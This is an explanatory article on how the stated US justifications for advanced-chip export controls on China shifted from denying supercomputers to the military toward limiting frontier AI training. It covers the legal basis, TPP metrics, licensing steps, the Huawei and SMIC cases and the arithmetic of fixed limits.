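# How the US Justification for Chip Export Controls on China Changed, from Military Use to Frontier AI Models

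## How a chip export control works and where its purpose is stated

US export controls on advanced chips forbid companies to send certain processors, and computers built around them, to certain buyers without a government licence. China is the main target. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. In 2015 they covered four Chinese supercomputing institutions that the US government connected with nuclear weapons work. By November 2026 they extended to data centres in third countries that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese AI companies. Officials first justified the controls by citing weapons laboratories, and later by citing military AI, the most capable AI models and the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. For a time in 2025 and 2026 they also argued for selling China some chips, so that its developers would keep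 depending on American technology.

### The legal basis

BIS publishes its controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. From 2001, presidential declarations of emergency kept these regulations in force because the older export statute had lapsed. The Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, gave the regulations permanent authority, according to CM Trade Law's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018).

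The Act permits export controls for national security and foreign policy. Its statement of policy, in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, allows the government to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. The government may also restrict exports when doing so significantly furthers foreign policy or meets an international obligation. In either case, it must first weigh the effect on the US economy and restrict exports only as far as necessary. The statement also lists the purposes of the controls, which include keeping goods out of weapons of mass destruction and military programmes that pose a threat, preserving the "qualitative military superiority of the United States", and protecting human rights.

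That statement does not mention AI, but one paragraph covers technological leadership. Congress declared that national security requires the United States to lead in science, engineering and manufacturing. It added that this leadership depends on American firms competing in world markets, and it told officials to keep checking that controls do not damage US leadership. A supporter of tighter controls and a chip company asking for a licence can therefore both cite the paragraph. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) treats this tension between security and export sales as a problem that Congress and presidents have faced for decades.

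### Why chips matter to AI, and how BIS measures them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and running the model applies the finished weights to new questions. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed to draw images on screens, do many of these multiplications at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calls them the de facto standard for training and running AI models. "Compute" is the usual word for the total number of operations, or for the capacity of the chips that perform them.

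The time that a training run takes follows from simple arithmetic:

T = C / (N × P × u)

Here C is the total number of operations the training needs, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip, and u is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips run below their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations and a company has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, running at 40 per cent of peak. Together the chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so training takes about 29 days. With chips half as fast, the company would need either 20,000 chips or 58 days. An export control limits N and P. It does not directly affect C, which better algorithms can reduce, or u, which better software can raise.

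BIS decides which chips to control using a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look faster or slower by quoting its speed in a different format.

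Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, for example, lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the numbers in the table are zeros in a set pattern, which lets it skip them. BIS counts operations on ordinary tables, so the figure halves to 989.5. Multiplying that by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit speed gives the same TPP, since 3,958 halves to 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. The main limit in the BIS chip entry is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP. A second measure, performance density, catches chips designed to stay just under the limit.

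TPP leaves out memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, by the Washington think tank IFP, describes the newer H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, and the two chips have the same TPP. A fixed limit also becomes outdated quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, so most new data-centre chips soon exceed a limit that only the fastest once did.

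### Three kinds of control

BIS can control a product, a customer or use, or something that a foreign factory makes with American technology. Most chip rules combine these.

Product controls start from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the chip entry, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries, so that the chip controls would still apply to a product listed for another reason. Whether a listed product needs a licence depends on the destination. A requirement that covers every buyer in a country is called a country-wide control. The 2023 changes extended chip licensing to 43 countries to stop resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher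 Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

End-user controls apply to named customers. The best known is the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending specified items to a listed organisation without a licence. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. They usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the EAR includes awareness that it is highly probable. BIS can also inform a company in writing that a particular sale needs a licence.

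The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains an end-use control of this kind. It applies to chips bound for any data centre in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 TPP, which 758 H100s would exceed.

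Most advanced chips are made outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule keeps Nvidia's AI chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces, under US law even if they never enter the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the rule several times. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), for instance, extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment.

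### One shipment, from classification to decision

Suppose a distributor wants to send 1,000 H200s from Taiwan to a cloud company in Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule puts the chips under US jurisdiction, so the distributor has to classify them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the H200's TPP as 15,832. Because that is over 4,800, the chip falls under paragraph "a" of entry 3A090.

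Exporters normally classify their own goods, but a chip factory must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set up this and other checks to keep Chinese designers from ordering controlled chips by describing them as uncontrolled. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

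The distributor next checks the destination. The official reason for control on 3A090.a is "regional stability", as a correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirms, so a shipment to China needs a licence unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) distinguishes two exceptions. Notified Advanced Computing lets exporters send some chips to China after notifying the Bureau, while Advanced Computing Authorized covers certain other destinations and some transfers within China without notice. The distributor can use neither, because a data-centre chip this powerful does not qualify.

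The distributor also checks the Entity List and asks who will use the chips and for what. If nothing rules out the sale, it applies online. According to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, the application must state the combined TPP of the chips, which in this case is 15,832,000.

Officials from Commerce and other departments then review the license application under a licensing policy, which often determines the outcome for China. They reject an application under a presumption of denial unless the applicant shows why they should approve it, whereas case-by-case review requires them to weigh each application on its facts. The H200 moved to case-by-case review in January 2026, with conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, the exporter must prove that the sale will not delay American orders or take advanced manufacturing capacity from American customers. Total shipments of the product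 to China may not exceed half of those to buyers in the United States.

### Where to read a justification

A reader can learn almost nothing from the phrase "regional stability" about why the distributor needs a licence. The fullest official answer is usually in the preamble, the explanation that BIS prints in the Federal Register ahead of the legal text. Lawyers check the preamble and other departments normally comment on it before it is published, so it is the best evidence of the purpose the government has committed itself to. It is weaker evidence of motive, because BIS has to fit every control under national security or foreign policy and would have reason to describe a commercially driven rule in those terms too. Courts seldom test the reasoning, because the Act exempts BIS from the ordinary judicial review of agency rules (U.S. Code, 2019, section on administrative procedure).

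A press release is also an official statement, but it has no legal force, and its writers choose what to stress. Speeches and testimony can't change what a rule covers either, but they can be franker. They show how a named official argued for a policy before a particular audience, and in a hearing legislators can press for an answer that is missing from the rule's preamble. Statements by members of Congress praising a rule are even weaker evidence of its purpose, because they did not write it.

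Accounts of the same rule can differ on its purpose. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train and run advanced models, and that such models could support work on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions none of these dangers and presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

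BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this attribution as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The law firm also questions whether the 2018 Act covers rented computing.

Analysts often infer a rule's aim from what it does. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, an overview from early 2025, gives the goal of the October 2022 controls as cutting China off from the equipment for large AI training runs. In the preamble to that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote about China's defence modernisation and military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. It mentioned AI as one of the things that advanced chips and supercomputers improve. The overview may well be right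 about what some officials wanted, but its reading is an inference and needs support from something an official wrote or said.

Later official summaries also need to be read carefully. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules together as restricting chips "critical for military advantage", a simpler account than either rule gives on its own.

### The policy rounds from 2015 to November 2026

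The table lists the main rounds and where each aim appears. Some rounds produced no rule. In August 2022 and April 2025 the government acted through letters to companies, and the public learned the reason from what Nvidia told its investors. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement instead. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises the statement's warning that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies may be a sign of a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use. The table's wording for December 2024 follows *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), and its wording for the AI Diffusion Rule follows the rule's own preamble.

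| Date | Measure | Stated aim | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Four Chinese supercomputing institutions join the Entity List | Keep US processors out of nuclear weapons work | Rule |
| June 2019 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker, and four related organisations join the Entity List | Deny US parts to supercomputer builders with military ties | Rule |
| May and August 2020 | Wider foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Stop Huawei getting round its Entity List restrictions | Press releases |
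| April 2021 | Seven more supercomputing organisations join the Entity List | Deny support for military modernisation and advanced weapons | Press release |
| August 2022 | Letters require licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Prevent military use or diversion | Nvidia's report to investors |
| October 2022 | Country-wide chip controls and a supercomputer end-use control | Counter China's military modernisation, including through AI | Rule |
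| October 2023 | New chip limits and wider country coverage | Close loopholes; restrict chips critical for military advantage | Rule and press release |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment; 140 Entity List additions | Impair China's ability to make advanced chips with military uses | Press release |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models and large chip clusters | Rule |
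| January 2025 | Due diligence rule for chip factories | Protect national security and help factories comply | Rule |
| April 2025 | Letter requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | Prevent use in Chinese supercomputers | Nvidia's report to investors |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule; warning on model training | Prevent weapons and military-intelligence uses | Policy statement |
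| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 again | Keep Chinese developers on American technology | Officials' remarks |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Permit sales that leave American supply intact | Licence conditions |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Hinder the training of advanced models on rented chips | Rule |

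## Denying chips to the Chinese military, up to 2022

Until October 2022, the US withheld chips from China mainly because of who the customer was. Ordinary Chinese companies and universities could buy advanced American processors, but the armed forces and weapons programmes could not. BIS wrote this distinction into a microprocessor rule in January 2003. Over the next two decades, it named more organisations as military, broadened its definition of military use, and extended its controls to some chips made abroad.

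### Civilian sales with a military exception

Before 2003, BIS used a speed limit to decide which general-purpose microprocessors, the main processors in ordinary computers, needed an export licence. The agency raised the limit repeatedly as chips got faster. In January 2002 President Bush announced that exporters could use licence exceptions for chips running at up to 12,000 million theoretical operations per second, up from 6,500 million. One of these exceptions, License Exception CIV, allowed sales without a licence to civilian customers in a group of countries that included China. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), which later became BIS, excluded military customers and uses from this exception.

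A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the speed limit on general-purpose microprocessors for most destinations. In *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003), the agency explained that manufacturers produced these chips in huge numbers and sold them through many channels, for products such as personal computers and mobile phones. It did not want to spend limited resources policing mass-market goods. The change also followed an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

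BIS kept a narrower restriction for military customers. An exporter still needed a licence for the faster chips if it knew, or BIS had told it, that the chips were for a military end-use or end-user in China or another country of national security concern. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. "Military end-use" meant building the chip into a weapon or other military item, or into something designed to develop, produce or operate one. "Military end-user" meant the armed services, the national guard and police, intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work was intended to support a military end-use.

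The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* (2003) gives eight kinds of examples, including cruise missiles, targeting radar, drones and electronic warfare systems, but not supercomputers.

Because the licence requirement depended on what the seller knew, a processor could be sold freely to a Shanghai computer shop but needed a licence if sold to an air force laboratory. The shop could then sell the processor on to the laboratory, which was an obvious way round the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in December 2014 with *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014), which extended the restriction to transfers inside a country. A Chinese distributor that had bought its chips legally now needed a US licence to pass them to the army, though BIS had little means of detecting such transfers.

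### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

Two months later, on 18 February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to named institutions. It added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, to the Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Weapons designers can use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and study a warhead without setting one off.

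BIS did not name the chip company in the notice. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the October 2022 controls, identifies it as Intel and says the Obama administration blocked the company's sales of high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres.

This was a strong case for an end-user control. The main buyer belonged to the armed forces, the US government could name the machines, and the danger was specific. BIS offered little public evidence, though, and stated its accusation only as something "believed". Its licensing policy was also milder than the accusation suggests. BIS promised to review applications for the four institutions case by case. In the same notice, it set a presumption of denial for seven Pakistani and Emirati names, which it linked to the Haqqani Network and other extremist groups.

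In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed five more organisations, for reasons that varied among them. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) described Sugon, NUDT and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military customers and uses. The Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and its mission was to support military modernisation.

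The other three were a Sugon subsidiary called Higon and two chip companies in which Higon held stakes. BIS listed them because their ownership created a "significant risk" that they would become involved in activities against US interests. It did not accuse any of them of military work.

BIS had also broadened the danger it cited. It now said it had listed NUDT in 2015 over "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", although the 2015 notice mentioned only nuclear explosive activities.

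By April 2021 the stated reasons had broadened further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covered four more national supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. The bureau accused the seven of supporting China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, without specifying which organisation had done what. The headline of the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) mentions military modernisation but not weapons of mass destruction. All seven faced a presumption of denial.

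These centres were harder to classify than a military university. One of the addresses BIS gave for the Zhengzhou centre was a room in the Institute of Drug Research at Zhengzhou University. The address doesn't show what the centre's computers were used for, but it does show how close the listed organisations could be to ordinary science.

### The wider military end-use rule of 2020

The Entity List covers only organisations that BIS has already identified. BIS relied on exporters to recognise military customers that were not on the list, and in April 2020 it began requiring much more of exporters.

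Alongside the microprocessor rule, BIS had since 2007 required licences for a range of other goods bound for military uses in China. An exporter could still supply a listed item to a military organisation without a licence under this rule if the item was for civilian use. The Federal Register (2020) sets out the main changes to the requirement. BIS extended it to military end-users in China, so selling them a listed item required a licence whatever the item's use. It broadened "military end-use" to include anything that supports or contributes to operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling, refurbishing, developing or producing military items. It also added many more goods, including electronics and telecommunications equipment, and adopted a presumption of denial for licence applications.

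BIS said exporters would need to check Chinese customers more carefully because of China's "widespread civil-military integration". It also said it received only about two or three licence applications a year for military uses in China and for military uses or users in Russia and Venezuela. BIS thought exporters rarely applied because they expected to be turned down, but the number would also be low if exporters seldom realised that a customer was military.

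On the same day, BIS abolished License Exception CIV, its exception for civilian customers. Kelley Drye's *BIS Imposes Significant Additional Restrictions on Exports* notes that BIS would now review the affected transactions one by one before export. According to Reed Smith (2020), the department made the change because it believed China, Russia and Venezuela were acquiring American technology by pretending it was for civilian use.

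The rule was meant to separate military from civilian customers, but the law firm Covington's *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020) warned that under the new definitions a large number of Chinese organisations might count as military end-users, depending on how BIS interpreted "support". Exporters would then need a licence to sell them any item covered by the rule, even one with no military purpose.

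### Huawei and SMIC

The most effective end-user control of the period targeted Huawei, the telecommunications and phone company. On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, citing a federal indictment that accused the company of violating US sanctions on Iran. The day before, as Winston & Strawn note, President Trump had signed an executive order on securing the supply chain for communications technology, which addressed the risk of using foreign equipment in American networks. That risk is a reason not to buy from Huawei, but it does not by itself explain why American companies should not sell chips to it. Neither the sanctions case nor the order depended on Huawei supplying the PLA, although critics often raised the company's military links.

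The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* calls the first Trump administration's method mostly an "actor-based approach", meaning that it restricted named companies. This left a large gap with Huawei, because chips made in Taiwan often fell outside US jurisdiction. Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could therefore keep sending designs to TSMC, which made the chips with American equipment.

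BIS closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on U.S. Exports to China, Russia and Venezuela*, from the spring of 2020, reported that cabinet officials had agreed to use the rule against chips made with American equipment, such as those from TSMC. In May 2020 BIS required a licence for chips that Huawei designed and a foreign factory made with certain American technology or equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so in August BIS extended the requirement to those whenever Huawei was a party to the sale.

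The extension worked, and CSIS writes that the rule devastated HiSilicon and forced it out of the market for several years. Huawei was much easier to control than a secret military buyer because its chips had to come from one of very few advanced factories, whose operators knew whose designs they were making and needed American equipment to stay in business. BIS could enforce the rule through the factory without tracing chips across China. The case therefore shows that controls can badly hurt a named company, but it is weaker evidence that they can keep chips from an army.

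The military justification applied more directly to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. When BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, the agency cited military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and organisations in China's military industry. SMIC denied having military customers. BIS set a presumption of denial for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below, and reviewed other items case by case.

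The accusation alone does not easily explain this distinction. If SMIC was dangerous because it might supply the military, its older production lines were dangerous too, since weapons also use older chips. BIS may have wanted to spare ordinary trade, or it may already have cared about how advanced China's chip industry became, whoever the customers were. The listing fits either explanation, and the second resembles the arguments for a technological lead that officials made openly in 2022.

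### Whether sellers could keep chips from the military

The policy could succeed only if American companies could identify military customers and refused to supply them, and if other buyers did not pass the chips on to the military.

BIS reported in 2019 that NUDT had kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the Entity List. The alias should have been easy to recognise, because "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defence science and technology". If suppliers missed it, they were probably doing little more than checking customers' names against the English list. In the 2015 notice, BIS had already defended listing organisations without warning by arguing that advance notice would encourage them to set up aliases and change addresses.

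BIS did not disclose what NUDT bought under its second name. CSIS claims that the 2015 restriction ended direct sales but failed completely to stop sales through shell companies. It also says that NUDT's newer supercomputers still used the latest banned Xeon chips, but does not identify the machines. Finding a Xeon in one of them would not prove evasion, because BIS could have approved the sale under the case-by-case policy it applied to the university until 2019, when it switched to a presumption of denial. Public evidence firmly supports the finding that NUDT kept buying under another name, which is already a serious problem for the policy, but the claim about Xeons rests on CSIS.

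The policy seems to have stopped direct sales to the Chinese military. CSIS criticizes the policy but accepts that American companies stopped making such sales. However, the military did not need to buy directly from these companies to get chips.

The best evidence on the Chinese military's use of American AI chips comes from 66,000 purchasing records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined these records for *Silicon Twist* and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, a category that included GPUs and other processors suited to training AI systems. Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of them. The researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers, which suggests that the military still depended on American designs.

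Seven Chinese intermediary companies supplied the chips, and none of them was on the Entity List or the separate list of military end-users. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) describes a route through intermediaries and dummy corporations, but CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips had needed an export licence from the United States or any other government.

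CSET gives two reasons. Most of the purchases were of GPUs, which BIS did not control as a product at the time. The military end-user rule also did not cover foreign-made chips shipped from outside the United States, even if an American company had designed them. An Nvidia GPU could therefore go from Taiwan to a Chinese dealer and then to the PLA without falling under the rule. The records are stronger evidence of gaps in the law than of violations, and better enforcement of the existing rules would have stopped few of these sales.

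The purchases were also small, averaging about four chips per contract. Even if all 97 chips had been H100s, which Nvidia had not yet released, they would have taken about eight years to complete the training run that 10,000 H100s complete in 29 days. Published contracts leave out secret purchases, so 97 is a minimum, and many military uses need only a few chips. The study establishes that PLA units could get American AI chips through ordinary dealers, but not whether they could get thousands. CSET researchers have since examined thousands of PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses them to argue for tighter limits.

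### How military-civil fusion weakened the distinction

Hidden resale is an enforcement problem. China's policy of military-civil fusion raised the more basic possibility that many Chinese customers were both civilian and military. One of the policy's objectives, according to a US Defense Department account cited by CSET, is to acquire dual-use technology for military purposes.

A company's status can therefore change after the sale. An exporter may correctly identify a server manufacturer as a commercial business, and a year later the manufacturer may win a contract with a missile laboratory. Sugon sold to both commercial and military customers and was unusually open about it. CSIS cites Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, as a less clear case. Cambricon was not on the Entity List in October 2022, although its customers included companies on the list that supplied supercomputers to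 the military.

The military can also benefit from American chips without receiving any. CSET found that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy American chips for their own use. Suppose a company trains an image-recognition model on its own GPUs and sells the software to the air force. The GPUs never leave the company's building, so no tracking system would find a diverted chip. Exporters could prevent this only by refusing to sell to the civilian company.

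This left sellers uncertain. Akin Gump asked in *BIS Announces the Elimination of License Exception CIV* whether exporters to a country that openly pursued military-civil fusion should presume that dual-use goods were for the military, and what checks could overcome that presumption. A customer's certificate would be of limited use if the customer did not know who its own buyers would be.

Military-civil fusion is evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but it does not show that every company cooperates or that a given shipment of chips will help the PLA. If the policy alone were enough to classify a buyer as military, every Chinese buyer would qualify, and an end-user control would become a country-wide one. BIS did not go that far in 2020. It cited civil-military integration as a reason for exporters to take more care, on the assumption that careful exporters could still tell military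 customers from civilian ones. CSIS interprets the October 2022 controls as the Biden administration giving up that assumption for high-end chips.

### The case for targeted controls

Defenders of the older approach can reply that it never needed to stop every chip. A military buyer that has to use dealers and false names probably pays more and waits longer. It may also get no technical support from the manufacturer, and it has more trouble placing a large order unnoticed. The small contracts in the CSET study are consistent with that difficulty, though those units may have needed only small orders. Neither CSET nor BIS compares what the PLA paid with what ordinary customers paid, so the size of any extra cost is unknown.

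The approach also preserved a large market for American chip designers. China consumed about a quarter of the world's AI chips, according to CSET, and a full embargo would cost those designers billions of dollars a year. CSET argued that an embargo would alienate Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories made most of these chips, and endanger the American industry's ability to keep innovating. That ability mattered for security as well as commerce, because US control over chips depended on American companies staying ahead.

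Ryan Fedasiuk, *Silicon Twist*'s lead author, attributed the identification problem partly to a lack of staff. He wanted the government to hire more analysts who could read Chinese and follow the defence industry through public sources. His study partly supports him, because a small team found seven military suppliers in published records, and BIS could have listed them all. But CSET itself compared chasing such suppliers to "whack-a-mole", because the military could turn to other dealers.

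CSET preferred to control chips by their technical characteristics, in cooperation with the countries that made them. Officials could then screen sales of the chips most useful for training AI while leaving the rest of the trade alone. This would have closed the gap for uncontrolled GPUs from foreign factories, but a civilian company could still have trained a model on its own chips and sold it to the PLA, because a licensing officer would still have had to decide whether to trust the company. In October 2022 BIS adopted technical limits, but it applied them to buyers throughout China.

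## Keeping as large a lead as possible

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS published those limits, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a reason for chip controls that did not depend on who the customer was. In the prepared text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022), he said the United States had long tried to keep a "relative" advantage over competitors in certain key technologies, using a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He thought this no longer suited the times, and said that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

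Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit on exports as technology improves, so a competitor can buy better chips every few years, but never the newest. The microprocessor limit that President Bush nearly doubled in January 2002 worked roughly this way. Sullivan cited no rule that fixed the gap at two generations, and CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column on the speech, describes the old practice as keeping adversaries "several" generations behind. In either case, officials could approve a sale once the product was old enough. The new aim was to keep as large a lead as possible, so any sale that narrowed the gap counted against it, however old the product.

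Sullivan was talking about chips. He listed AI among the important computing technologies, but he did not say that the United States should have the largest possible lead in AI models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later applied his phrase more loosely, to "force multiplier technologies like AI". The only country Sullivan named in the passage on export controls was Russia. He said that sanctions had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and that controls could over time "degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities. Degrading those capabilities goes beyond staying ahead, because it makes the adversary weaker than it already is.

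The speech explained a policy already well under way. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and Nvidia received its letters in August. Sullivan's words are therefore good evidence of how the White House wanted people to understand the policy, but weaker evidence of why officials first proposed it.

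### Chips, total computing power, models and military use

Sullivan did not say how to measure a lead. It could mean better chips, more total compute, better AI models or better military use of AI, and a country can gain in one of these without gaining in the others.

A lead in chips can mean that American companies design better chips than Chinese companies do, or that buyers in America can get better chips than buyers in China. An export ban immediately widens the gap between buyers, but it may narrow the gap between designers. According to CSIS, critics argued in 2022 that Chinese designers could not win customers because Nvidia and AMD made better products, and could not improve enough without the income and scale that customers bring. The critics said the ban would send them those customers. In the ban's first years, however, Nvidia kept many of its Chinese buyers by selling them modified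 chips. According to The Wire China, the company's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

Total compute depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best AI chip made in China. But they estimate that Chinese companies like Huawei had only 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025. A country's total compute can also be misleading, because ten companies with 10,000 chips each cannot train as large a model in a month as one company with 100,000.

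More compute lets a company train a larger model, but a rival with better algorithms or data may still produce a better one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its engineers made up for the slower connections with better software. A company may also use some of its compute to serve customers, which leaves less for training.

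Military use is even further removed. An army with an excellent model still has to build it into equipment and planning, test it, and train people to use and trust it. Armies may also manage with poor chips. If Sullivan was right about the dishwashers, Russia kept its equipment working with parts far behind the best. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence of any military using an advanced generative model that gave it a new and decisive capability. That is a fair point about the public record, but armed forces would have good reason to hide such a capability.

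### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

Suppose BIS bans chips above a certain speed and never changes the limit. If the best chip improves by a factor g every year while the permitted chip stays the same, the gap between them after t years is:

gap = g^t

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU grew by 68.7 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025, so g is 1.687. At that rate, a permitted chip that starts level with the best one is 4.8 times slower than the best one available after three years and 13.7 times slower after five. The result is very sensitive to g. The research institute Epoch AI, which counted a wider range of hardware and grouped it differently, found growth of only 36 per cent a year, which would make the permitted chip 4.7 times slower after five years.

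Under a sliding scale, the permitted chip improves as fast as the best one, so the gap stays constant. Nvidia released new chip designs about every two years, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so staying two generations ahead means a four-year lead. At growth of 1.687 times a year, that is a gap of 8.1 times (1.687⁴). A fixed limit that starts at the level of the best chip takes four years to produce the same gap. Until then, it permits better chips than the sliding scale does, even though it is supposed to be the tougher policy. BIS shortened the wait by setting its October 2022 limit at about the level of the best chip of 2020, although a second condition, on the speed of connections between chips, allowed some faster chips.

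A Chinese company can respond by buying more of the weaker chips. To match one new chip it needs g^t old ones, which together cost less than g^t times as much because the best chips have also become more expensive. Their launch prices rose by 22.7 per cent a year and their power consumption by 8.6 per cent. The old chips therefore cost (1.687 / 1.227)^t times as much as the new one and use (1.687 / 1.086)^t times as much power. The table assumes that the permitted chip keeps its original price.

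| Years since the limit | Old chips needed to match one new chip | Cost compared with the new chip | Power compared with the new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 4 | 8.1 | 3.6 times | 5.8 times |
| 5 | 13.7 | 4.9 times | 9.0 times |

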